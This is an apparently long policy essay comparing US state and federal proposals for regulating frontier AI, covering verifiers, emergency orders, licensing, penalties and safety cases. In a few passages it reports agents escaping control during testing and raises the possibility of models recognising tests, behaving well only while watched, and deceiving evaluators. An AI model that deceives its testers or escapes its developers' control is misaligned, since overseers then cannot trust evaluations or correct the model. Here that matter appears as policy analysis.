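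In the earlier example, a developer gains $20 million by hiding a flaw and has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, so it would take a fine of over $200 million to make hiding the flaw unprofitable. California would have to find more than 200 separate violations to fine the developer that much. It might find several in one episode, since Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws do not clearly cap penalties by the day, but 200 is unlikely. Bad publicity and private lawsuits may deter a developer more than the fine does.

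Developers pay for their own assessments and reports, and in Illinois for the audit as well. California's taxpayers cover the state's work under SB 53, which charges developers nothing for it. New York divides the full cost of administering its law among large developers, and Illinois does much the same. Neither statute specifies whether the shares depend on revenue, the number of models or something else.

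New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they pay their share and file a disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, not safety. A developer that fails to file is fined $1,000 a day.

### Can outsiders do the investigating?

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53 as a way to produce evidence while policymakers still know too little to write detailed rules. Developers have most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices and makes them disclose the basis for those practices. Governments can then check the claims and write better laws. The Midas Project's complaint supports part of this argument. A small group with no special access found a possible breach within days by comparing two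 public documents, at no cost to the state.

But the group could not test whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in the sense that OpenAI's experts meant, and it could not see their internal judgments. According to the complaint in the lawsuit, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but acknowledged more than 80 to investigators. If that is right, someone who relied on the company's publications would have known about no more than a third of them. *Trust but Verify* concludes that California needs stronger outside evaluation and must make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

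Illinois law lets a developer's auditor see the unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary for the audit, although the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. These rules are stricter than the published terms of the White House Accord, but the developer still chooses the auditor.

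The auditor checks whether the developer substantially complied with the law's requirements, including its own framework, so a developer that follows a weak framework could still get a clean report. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and also sends the redacted copy to the state. Because the audit is annual and a developer may release several models a year, some models could be in use for months before an auditor examines how the developer assessed them.

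## The FRONTIER Act: outside verifiers raise concerns and the government must justify an order

An Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has kept its own promises, which may be weak. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would also make the largest developers hire an outside verifier to judge whether those promises are good enough. If a danger were urgent, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the model immediately, but would then have to justify the suspension with evidence.

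Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows the bill still in committee. It will expire with the current Congress in early January. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats will have a new chance to regulate AI when they control Congress next year, though President Trump has objected to anything that could hinder the industry.

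Trahan is already rewriting the bill. Her office released a summary of the new version on 19 November but had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is therefore the version to read for the exact procedure.

### Three sizes of developer

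The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in California's law. Every developer of such a model would have to publish a transparency report by the time of release and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill defines an incident more broadly than the state laws do, because it counts losing control of a model even if nobody gets hurt. Under that definition, OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that the Hugging Face break-in was not reportable.

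A "large" developer would also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check that it had followed the framework. A developer is "large" if it has more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Only a "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would need a verifier.

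A developer must meet both conditions to fall into a category. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion on AI but sold nothing would need neither an auditor nor a verifier, however capable its model.

### What the verifier has to decide

The verifier would judge whether the developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the bill's definition, this means that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This is the same calculation as in the opening example, where the model was acceptable only if the chance of a flaw was below 2%.

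Few organisations could do this calculation well. A team that can test a model on virology may not know what the model is worth to the economy. It would presumably ask the developer, which has an incentive to give a high figure.

The verifier would at least have good access to the facts. The developer must let it see unredacted records, speak to staff and examine systems, and the verifier must describe any material limit on its access in its report. It could find out how many tests the developer ran, which Milgrom's buyer needed to know but could not find out. The developer may impose only narrow security rules that protect trade secrets and confidential business information. By contrast, it may bar the yearly compliance auditor from taking notes.

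A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the verifiers. An applicant must set out its methods and staff qualifications, and show that it is independent of the AI industry.

### From a deficiency to a referral

The verifier must raise specific concerns. Its report must list any deficiencies it has found and the corrective actions it recommends. For example, a report dated 1 March might find that a developer's tests cannot establish whether its model would guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. The verifier might then recommend a larger trial and, until it ends, a block on detailed chemistry questions.

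The developer and the Under Secretary receive the report at the same time, which leaves less room for the developer to negotiate softer wording. By 15 March the developer must tell the verifier what it has done or intends to do. By 22 March the verifier must give a signed opinion on whether that is adequate. By 31 March the developer must send the Under Secretary this opinion with a summary of the main findings, and publish a redacted copy of the original report.

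If the verifier concludes that the developer's plan is inadequate, the consequences are limited. The July text sets no fine for rejecting a recommendation, as long as the developer answers truthfully and on time. The Under Secretary can require further assessments, and the published report may embarrass the company. But unless the danger is imminent, the bill gives officials no direct way to stop the model in response to the verifier's opinion.

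A developer also doesn't have to wait for the verifier before releasing a model. The verifier must report at least every six months, so after a March report its next might not be due until September, and the developer could release a new model in April. The verifier must file an extra report within seven days if it decides that new information or new capabilities have invalidated its earlier conclusions, but it would first have to find out about them.

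The verifier's work also covers models that the developer uses only internally, so it includes the period before release, which lawyers say may fall outside the EU's AI Act.

If the verifier decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then issue an emergency order, but does not have to.

### Forty-five days

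An emergency order can suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary may issue one against any frontier developer, with or without a verifier's referral.

The order begins as provisional, and to issue it the Secretary needs only a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The technical assessment can come later. The Secretary must first give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. If the danger is too urgent for that, the Secretary must explain so in writing. Unlike the June letter to Anthropic, which gave no reasons, the order must describe the source of the risk "with reasonable particularity", the conditions under which the Secretary would lift the order, and any corrective action by the developer that could remove the danger.

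The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold the hearing and rule. If the developer waits until the last day to ask, the timetable looks like this:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 3 | Deadline for sending Congress a copy |
| 10 | Deadline for the developer to request a hearing |
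| 40 | Deadline for the Secretary's ruling |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses |
| 130 to 135 | A final order issued between days 40 and 45 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it |

The Secretary can issue a final order only after the ruling and while the provisional order is still in force, which on this timetable leaves five days. A developer that asks on day 1 gets its ruling by day 31, and the provisional order lapses seven days after the ruling, on day 38 at the latest. A developer that never asks can face a final order any time between day 10 and day 45.

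If the Secretary takes no further action, the model becomes available again. The Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order unless the facts have materially changed. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new written finding based on the facts at that time. The developer can also apply to end the order early, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days, whereas Anthropic had no deadline to cite in June.

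At the hearing, the Secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order and "bear the burden of demonstrating that adequate evidence supports the order". The July text does not define "adequate evidence". Federal contracting rules use the same phrase for suspending a contractor, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief that the alleged misconduct occurred. If it means something similar here, the Secretary's burden is fairly light.

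The government's burden is lighter still because of how the bill defines the risk the Secretary has to show. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" of mass casualties or enormous damage, and an imminent one is a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". Read literally, the risk has to exist now, but the harm might be a year away. A developer would object that this makes "imminent" almost meaningless, and a court might agree. But on the literal reading, an inconclusive trial in which volunteers did somewhat better on stand-ins for nerve-agent tasks might be enough for an order. The European Commission would struggle to withdraw a model on the same evidence.

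### What a court could do

Under the bill, no court could review a provisional order while it was the only order in force, except to hear a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. The Secretary could therefore have imposed June's eighteen-day suspension and lifted it before any judge could review the evidence, and possibly before the hearing. Anthropic would have received reasons on the first day, but nobody outside the Commerce Department would have had to find them convincing, and the hearing officer may be someone the Secretary picks.

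A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court must set a schedule within ten days and move as fast as it can, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The judge could lift the order only after finding it "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. Under this standard, judges ask whether the official considered the evidence and gave a sensible explanation, rather than deciding the question afresh. In practice, the developer therefore bears a heavier burden of persuasion in court than the Secretary bears at the hearing.

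### The only lawful way to stop a model

The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A restriction imposed any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue.

This clause targets letters like the one in June, but it would work only if a developer could show why the official had acted. An official could send another export-control letter and give a different reason, such as concern about foreign intelligence services. A letter that gave no reason would be even harder to challenge, because the developer would have to prove the motive from other evidence.

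The bill's definitions would also have changed the June dispute. Unlike California's law, the federal bill covers help with a "cyber weapon" if that help is not publicly available, so it could apply to the government's concern about Fable 5. Anthropic's best evidence was that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but this might not have helped it under the bill. The bill excludes risks from information that people could get elsewhere, but only from a source "other than a foundation model", and a rival chatbot is a foundation model. Anthropic could still have argued that help from several public chatbots is publicly available, and it is not obvious which side would have won.

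### Fines that grow by the day

The federal bill treats each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) describes the ordinary penalty as up to $1 million per violation per day.

| Conduct | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Knowingly false statement in a transparency report | $1 million per violation per day |
| Refusing a verifier access | $1 million per violation per day |
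| Material misrepresentation in the developer's reply to a verifier's report | $1 million per violation per day |
| Operating a frontier model without registering | $10,000 per day |
| Defying an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day |
| Wilfully defying an emergency order | $1 million per violation, ten years in prison, or both |

After 200 days, the fine for a single false statement would reach the $200 million needed to deter concealment in the opening example, if a court agreed that the violation continued for as long as the statement stood.

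The fine for refusing access should work better because a verifier knows when it has been refused, whereas a developer can hide a false statement. Since detection is almost certain, 20 days of fines would cancel the example's $20 million gain.

An emergency order is different because of the money involved. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $109 million a day, so a $10 million daily fine would take about 9% of it. A company might pay that for a few weeks to keep a popular model running, but its executives are unlikely to risk the ten years in prison that anyone who wilfully directs a violation could face.

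The verifier faces less legal risk. The bill forbids it from knowingly making a material misrepresentation but sets no fine for doing so. It also protects a licensed verifier from lawsuits after a catastrophe, unless the victim proves by clear and convincing evidence that the verifier's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A verifier that was merely careless would therefore owe the victims nothing. Without some protection, though, probably few would accept the work, since one missed flaw could lead to claims many times larger than the verifier's fees.

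The main sanction against a verifier is the loss of its licence. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models the verifier verified fall short, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a reason to report problems, but it might also lead them to list every problem they can think of to protect their licences.

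### Who pays the verifier

Developers would hire and pay both their auditors and their verifiers. The July text bans auditors from having financial ties with the developer or accepting any payment that depends on the result, but it leaves the Under Secretary to write the detailed conflict-of-interest regulations for verifiers.

These rules cannot remove the most obvious conflict of interest. Only a handful of companies are rich enough to count as very large developers, so a verifier might depend on two or three clients. Even without an illegal bonus, it would know that a harsh report could lose it a contract.

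Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For about half of the plants, chosen at random, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated the measurements at some plants. In the second year, these auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

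Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

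Even if every plant in the 7% was over the limit, the ordinary auditors caught only about 12% of violators. In the opening example, a test had to catch about 65% of flaws to be worth relying on, so using an audit system as bad as Gujarat's to decide whether to release that model would do more harm than good.

AI verifiers may not behave as badly as Gujarat's auditors did, because their reports go straight to a regulator that can revoke their licence, and a false report might become widely known. But their work would be harder to check, since two competent teams could honestly disagree about whether a safety framework is adequate, whereas a second team can measure the smoke from a chimney again. The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how well any one of them would work alone.

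The bill allows at least one of Gujarat's reforms. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings, and could do this at random, using a different verifier. Random assignment and central payment would be harder to add, because the bill requires each developer to retain its own verifier. If the sponsors changed only one thing in this part of the bill, that requirement would be a good choice.

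Checking verifiers also requires staff. Large developers would pay a registration fee, but unlike New York's charge, it would cover only the cost of running the register. Federal taxpayers would therefore fund the licensing of verifiers, the reading of their reports and any emergency hearings. The July text appropriates no money for this work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that only one line in the bill's definitions establishes the office responsible for most of it.

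### From a ceiling to a floor

The July text would have stopped states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing or incident reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the sponsors' summary listed the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the bill would displace. States could still have enforced laws that do not single out AI developers, so California's public nuisance claim against OpenAI would probably have survived.

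The same essay criticised the sponsors for dropping the whistleblower protections that appeared in an earlier draft. An employee could report an incident to the Under Secretary through a confidential channel, but the bill would not protect that employee from dismissal.

Other critics preferred the July version to what came before. Nat Purser works for AVERI, a research institute that wants audits of all frontier developers. In a press release republished by Capitol Releases, Purser praised the bill's narrower limits on state law and its "strong auditing provisions". ARI, an advocacy group, complained that the limits on states had no expiry date.

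Trahan's November revision would instead keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law and override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The article raises the question of who would decide which laws are more protective. California's 15-day deadline for reporting most incidents is plainly weaker than the federal 72 hours. Fines are harder to compare. New York can fine a developer $3 million for a repeat violation, while the federal bill starts at $1 million and adds more each day, so New York's fine is tougher for a two-day violation but weaker for a month-long one.

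### How much evidence should an order need?

Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge for a halt, but not order one itself. Anthropic's preference for a judge is understandable, since it drafted the bill a few months after the June suspension. A judge has no stake in the department's earlier decision, unlike a hearing officer whom the Secretary chose.

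Under the FRONTIER Act, the government stops the model first and justifies the order later. If it had to convince a judge first, the model would stay in use while the lawyers prepared, and the government might have to prove a danger with evidence held mostly by the developer.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) raises a broader version of this worry. It argues that if regulators may act only on strong evidence, they will systematically neglect dangers that are new or hard to study. It also notes that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more evidence to delay regulation. The paper argues that AI policy should first aim to produce the evidence, by requiring developers to document their systems, disclose information about them and open them to study.

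The FRONTIER Act partly meets this objection, because the verifier's access gives the government evidence that it could not easily get for itself. But the Secretary can suspend the model of *any* frontier developer, while only the very large ones have verifiers. The Secretary would have the same burden at a hearing against the laboratory that had spent $20 billion and sold nothing, but far less evidence to meet it. The July text also gives officials no general power to test a model themselves, although the EU's AI Office can do so.

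The reply to Casper and colleagues is that an official who can block a model without evidence could use that power to punish a developer for criticising the government, or to help one of its rivals. The developer might not dare to complain, because it would need the same official's goodwill for its next model. Requiring the official to show evidence makes such abuse harder and also exposes honest mistakes.

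The two sides conflict less if the standard of evidence rises with the length of the suspension. In the opening example, the model is worth 20. If it earns that evenly over a year, a 45-day suspension loses about 2.5. If a flaw would cause its 1,000 in damage within those 45 days, the suspension is worthwhile when the chance of a flaw is above about 0.25%. A year-long suspension loses the full 20, so the chance must be above 2%. A quick order on thin evidence can therefore make sense if it is short and extending it requires better evidence.

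The bill follows roughly this pattern, with a preliminary determination on day 0 and a written finding for a final order. Its weakness is that the Secretary's department judges the evidence at both stages. Letting a court review a provisional order after, say, two weeks would remove much of the danger of abuse without slowing the first response.

A court could do nothing when a verifier thinks a model's risks are unacceptable but nobody can call them imminent. ARI objects that the bill lets the developer decide whether to release such a model, because the developer weighs the costs and benefits itself and has a strong incentive to release. The verifier cannot delay the release, even if it disagrees in writing.

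## Bills that would require approval before release

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could release a model over its verifier's written objection unless someone thought the danger was imminent. Other proposals in Congress would take some or all of that decision away from the developer. Under the oldest one still pending, a developer would only have to cooperate to earn the right to release its model.

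### A test that nobody can fail

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) in September 2025. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as California's law. The Department of Energy would set up an evaluation programme within 90 days. Every developer of such a system would have to participate and hand over what the department requested, which could include the code, the training data and the weights. Nobody could release a covered system without taking part in the programme and providing the requested material.

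The department would offer classified tests, including attacks by experts as skilled as real adversaries, and give the developer a formal report on the risks. But the bill sets no standard that a system must meet. A developer could learn from the report that its model guides amateurs through making a nerve agent, and still release the model the next day. The bill has no procedure for refusing a release, so it also has no duty to give reasons for a refusal and no way to appeal one.

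The bill also sets no limit on how long the testing may take. This could matter a great deal because the bill does not define "participate". A developer would argue that it has participated once it has joined and answered every request, and so may release the model even if the department never runs a test. An official could argue that participation lasts until the tests are finished, which would let the department delay the release for as long as it likes. An official who disliked a model could then block it by sending one request after another, without having to explain why.

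The fine for breaking these rules is at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. That minimum is under 1% of OpenAI's daily revenue. Like the FRONTIER Act's fine for refusing a verifier access, this fine should deter developers from openly refusing to comply more than from hiding results. The bill has no separate penalty for false answers, although knowingly lying to a federal agency is already a crime. The bill provides no money for the programme and charges developers no fee.

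The bill makes more sense as a way to collect evidence than as a licence. The Secretary of Energy would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on standards and licensing. The programme would also draw up options for dealing with superintelligence, including nationalisation. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* welcomes this as a sign that the sponsors take superintelligence seriously. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

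Some of the evidence would be hard to collect. The department is supposed to estimate how likely a system is to cause a "significant erosion" of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets, and a classified laboratory test seems unlikely to show this.

### The Romney bill

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* had most of the parts that Hawley and Blumenthal later left out of their bill. Republican Mitt Romney and four other U.S. senators introduced it in December 2024, and it died when the Congress ended about two weeks later.

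A new office in the Commerce Department would have designed one evaluation for all developers. Each developer would have run it on its own model and sent in the results, and officials would have graded them against a standard rubric. The office could have required tests only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, so a developer would have known which risks concerned the government before filing.

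The evaluation measured risk against what a person could do without access to a frontier model covered by the bill. This baseline would have helped settle the argument of June 2026, when Anthropic defended Fable 5 by showing that other models could find the same software flaws. Under Romney's baseline, a developer could cite what models below the threshold already do, but not what its rivals' frontier models do. The FRONTIER Act would arguably rule out both comparisons.

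Any review had to end within 90 days of the office accepting the developer's notice. To prohibit a release, the head of the office had to determine that the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security, tell the developer within five days and explain why. The developer could then demand a second review, which had to end within another 90 days. If the office accepted a notice on 1 January, the developer might get a refusal in early April and, if it requested a second review at once, another decision in early July.

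The words "insufficiently mitigated" would have eased the official's burden, because the official could have refused a release by showing that a safeguard was missing or weak, without proving that anyone would use the model to build a weapon.

### The bills of December 2026

Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the two with Representative Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

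Of the three bills, the MONITOR Act is most clearly a licensing bill. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations, rather than the government, would examine the model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was delayed last summer while the company held daily talks with officials, and no statute specified what would end the delay.

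A licensing law normally keeps a product off the market until the regulator approves it. Some licensing laws instead treat the regulator's silence after a deadline as approval, so an overworked office can approve products by accident. Hashim and colleagues do not describe the MONITOR Act's deadline, though that clause deserves the closest reading in a licensing bill.

Licensing would also make a lenient verifier much more valuable to a developer. A harsh report might embarrass a developer under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, but it could cost the developer all the revenue from a model under a licensing law. If developers choose and pay their verifiers, the problem found in Gujarat, where auditors reported that dirty plants were clean, would probably be worse under licensing.

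Schiff argued in October that voluntary promises would not last because a company that puts safety first risks falling behind its competitors, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. This is a good reason to bind all companies to a common rule, but that rule need not require approval. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had earlier praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

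Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before developers released them or started using them internally. A model would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could also block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Unlike Milgrom's buyer, an evaluator could see and count the failed tests as well as the successful ones.

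The draft would let CAISI, the government's testing centre, limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This liability could give developers a reason to test their models even when no official is checking.

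The sponsors also promise civil penalties and due process (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In the announcement, Maloy said that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

| Proposal | Who produces the evidence | What decides whether the model is released |
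|---|---|---|
| Romney bill (2024) | The developer, using the government's test | Officials may prohibit release after a review |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | The Energy Department, using the developer's materials | Whether the developer has cooperated |
| SAFE AI Act (draft, 2026) | Government evaluators inside the company | Government standards, and the Secretary's power to block |
| MONITOR Act (2026) | Independent verification organisations | Government approval |

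Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem. Even 18 months may be too little time, because agreeing on a definition of "safe enough" will hardly be easier than agreeing on which cyberattacks companies must report. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the reporting definition was still unsettled four years after Congress passed the law requiring those reports.

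Representative Pramila Jayapal has a broader plan but has not yet introduced it as a bill. Every AI company would need a federal charter, and companies worth $1 billion or more would have to get theirs from Congress. High-risk systems would have to be shown to be safe in tests at isolated government facilities. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), charter fees would fund the regulator, and executives would sign safety certifications every quarter under penalty of perjury. The threat of prison for a false signature gives executives a reason to ask the engineers what they found, which a fine on the company may not.

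### Amodei's waiting period

A review before release does nothing about a model that a company is already using internally to help design its successor. Anthropic's chief executive tried to address this on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, and sets out five principles for a law.

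Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes a proposal that would require developers to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside evaluators would test models for biological, hacking, loss-of-control and national security risks. Regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Outside evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, an arrangement modeled on bank supervision.

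This goes well beyond the draft bill that Anthropic showed Congress weeks earlier. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the draft would let the government stop a model only by asking a federal judge, and only over a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The draft would also override some state laws, whereas Amodei now wants states to be free to demand more.

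The new element is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build the next frontier models. If a developer finished training such a model on 1 March, its researchers could not use it to improve its successors until some time between 30 April and 30 May, though they could use it for safety work. The wait would end unless a qualified agency extended it, so the agency would have to spot a problem within two or three months. The exception for safety work may be hard to police, since a tool that finds mistakes in a training run is useful both for safety work and for improving successors.

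Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026) calls this hopelessly short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, and discusses a case in which six more generations of Claude lead to a critical level of capability. Over six generations, 14-day waits add up to 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months, a meaningful delay if the models themselves are doing most of the work. Anthropic has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks.

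Amodei would also stop development at certain levels of capability until safety caught up. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* describes a checkpoint system in which a model that reached a threshold would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance or be used. This reverses the default of the waiting period, because a developer without the evidence cannot proceed. The essay proposes no thresholds, though the system's practical effect would depend on them.

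Critics on the left think any such scheme is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Under a ban, a developer could not win approval for such a system, whatever evidence it provided.

### The case for making developers show safety

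*Affirmative Safety* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) makes the general argument that a developer of high-risk AI should have to present a positive case that its activities keep risks below thresholds set by a regulator. The evidence would cover the model's behaviour, what researchers can learn about its inner workings, and how the developer trained it. It would also cover the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans. The approach borrows from industries such as nuclear power.

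The opening example includes two further reasons: the developer could test more cheaply and accurately than the regulator, and the possible damage was so large that even a small doubt justified refusal. The second reason is weaker for a model that could do only modest harm.

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) applies the principle by proposing that the largest AI projects be required to get approval before large-scale training and again before release, with monitoring afterwards. It models this process on the approval of drugs and aircraft. The paper openly acknowledges the difficulties, including deciding what a model must show to be considered ready and designing experiments that officials can rely on.

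A developer would need some way to set out its evidence. Buhl and colleagues recommend the safety case in *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024). A safety case has an objective, an argument, the evidence for the argument and a scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds. For the nerve-agent worry, the objective might be to keep the chance of contributing to an attack below the regulator's limit. The scope might be a public chat service, excluding any release of the weights. The argument could then run in five steps:

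1. An amateur who wants to make a nerve agent would get stuck at the synthesis.
2. The harmless stand-in tasks need the same skills as the synthesis.
3. The testers got the best out of the model, with its safeguards removed.
4. Volunteers using the model did no better on these tasks than volunteers with a search engine, within a stated margin.
5. Nothing that users could add before the next review, such as better software tools, would change the result.

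Without such a document, an official has to think of a danger and then find evidence for it, mostly from outside the company. With it, the official can read step 3 and ask how long the testers tried. If they tried for two afternoons, the argument has a gap that the developer has to fill. The official can raise this concern without having seen the model.

Researchers have since worked out cases of this kind in more detail. Goemans and colleagues (2024) published a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking ability. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones until each has a test to support it. Korbak and colleagues (2025) sketched a case covering an AI agent that a company uses internally. Experts try to make the agent steal data despite the company's controls, and the developer must then argue that the controls will work at least as well in real use. After last summer's escapes,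 that argument looks like the one to check first.

Small doubts add up over a long argument. A reviewer who is 99% sure of each of the five steps can be only about 95% sure of all five, if the doubts are unrelated. To be 98% sure of the whole argument, as the opening example required, the reviewer would need to be about 99.6% sure of each step. The model may still be safe if the argument fails, but the regulator would then be relying on luck.

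The reviewer can also miss a danger that isn't in the argument. Even a flawless argument about chemistry doesn't cover whether the model deceives its testers, so somebody still has to keep a list of dangers and look for new ones.

Safety cases can also become paperwork. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a box-ticking exercise. An AI developer that has already announced a launch date would be under similar pressure to reach the expected conclusion.

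### What if nobody can show that a model is safe?

Existing tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they are much worse at showing that it lacks one. Testers may have failed to find the right prompt, and a capable model might recognise a test and behave well until it ends. Nat Purser of the research institute AVERI told AP that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful. One objection is that a law requiring such proof would amount to a ban.

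One reply is to ask for a burden of evidence instead of a burden of proof. The developer would have to run specified kinds of tests, report all the results and explain what they leave uncertain. Developers can do this today, and a failure to do it would be easy to detect. That makes the law workable, but somebody still has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. If a developer's test were as weak as the regulator's in the opening example, the developer would have supplied evidence, but the chance of a flaw after a clean result would still be 2.6%, which is too high for release.

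Another reply is that a developer that cannot make a convincing case for releasing a model to everyone may be able to make one for releasing it to a few hundred vetted organisations. Anthropic did roughly this when it gave Mythos 5 to a small group and put more safeguards on the public version. When nobody can show that a model is safe even in that setting, withholding it is right if the chance of a serious flaw is several per cent, but gives up substantial benefits if the chance is one in a thousand. People disagree about approval largely because they disagree about that probability, and few of the bills would require anyone to estimate it.

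### Newcomers and queues

Approval may also protect the companies that already have it. If an application cost $20 million, OpenAI would earn that in less than five hours, while a young company might spend a fifth of its capital on it. Delay could hurt the young company more than the fee, because it would have nothing to sell while officials examined its model, whereas an established developer could keep selling its previous one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture, or bending the rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain.

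The usual way to spare smaller companies this burden is to exempt them. Amodei's law would apply only to frontier developers. According to Baker Botts, the framework behind Anthropic's draft bill covers a company with very large models if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or it spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The framework therefore covers a laboratory that spends heavily on research but sells nothing, while the FRONTIER Act's audits would not. But an exemption based on money lets a small company release a dangerous model if it finds a cheap way to build one. Basing the duty on the model and having the state pay for small developers' tests would be safer. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill comes fairly close to this, since the Energy Department would run the tests and the bill doesn't charge anyone for them.

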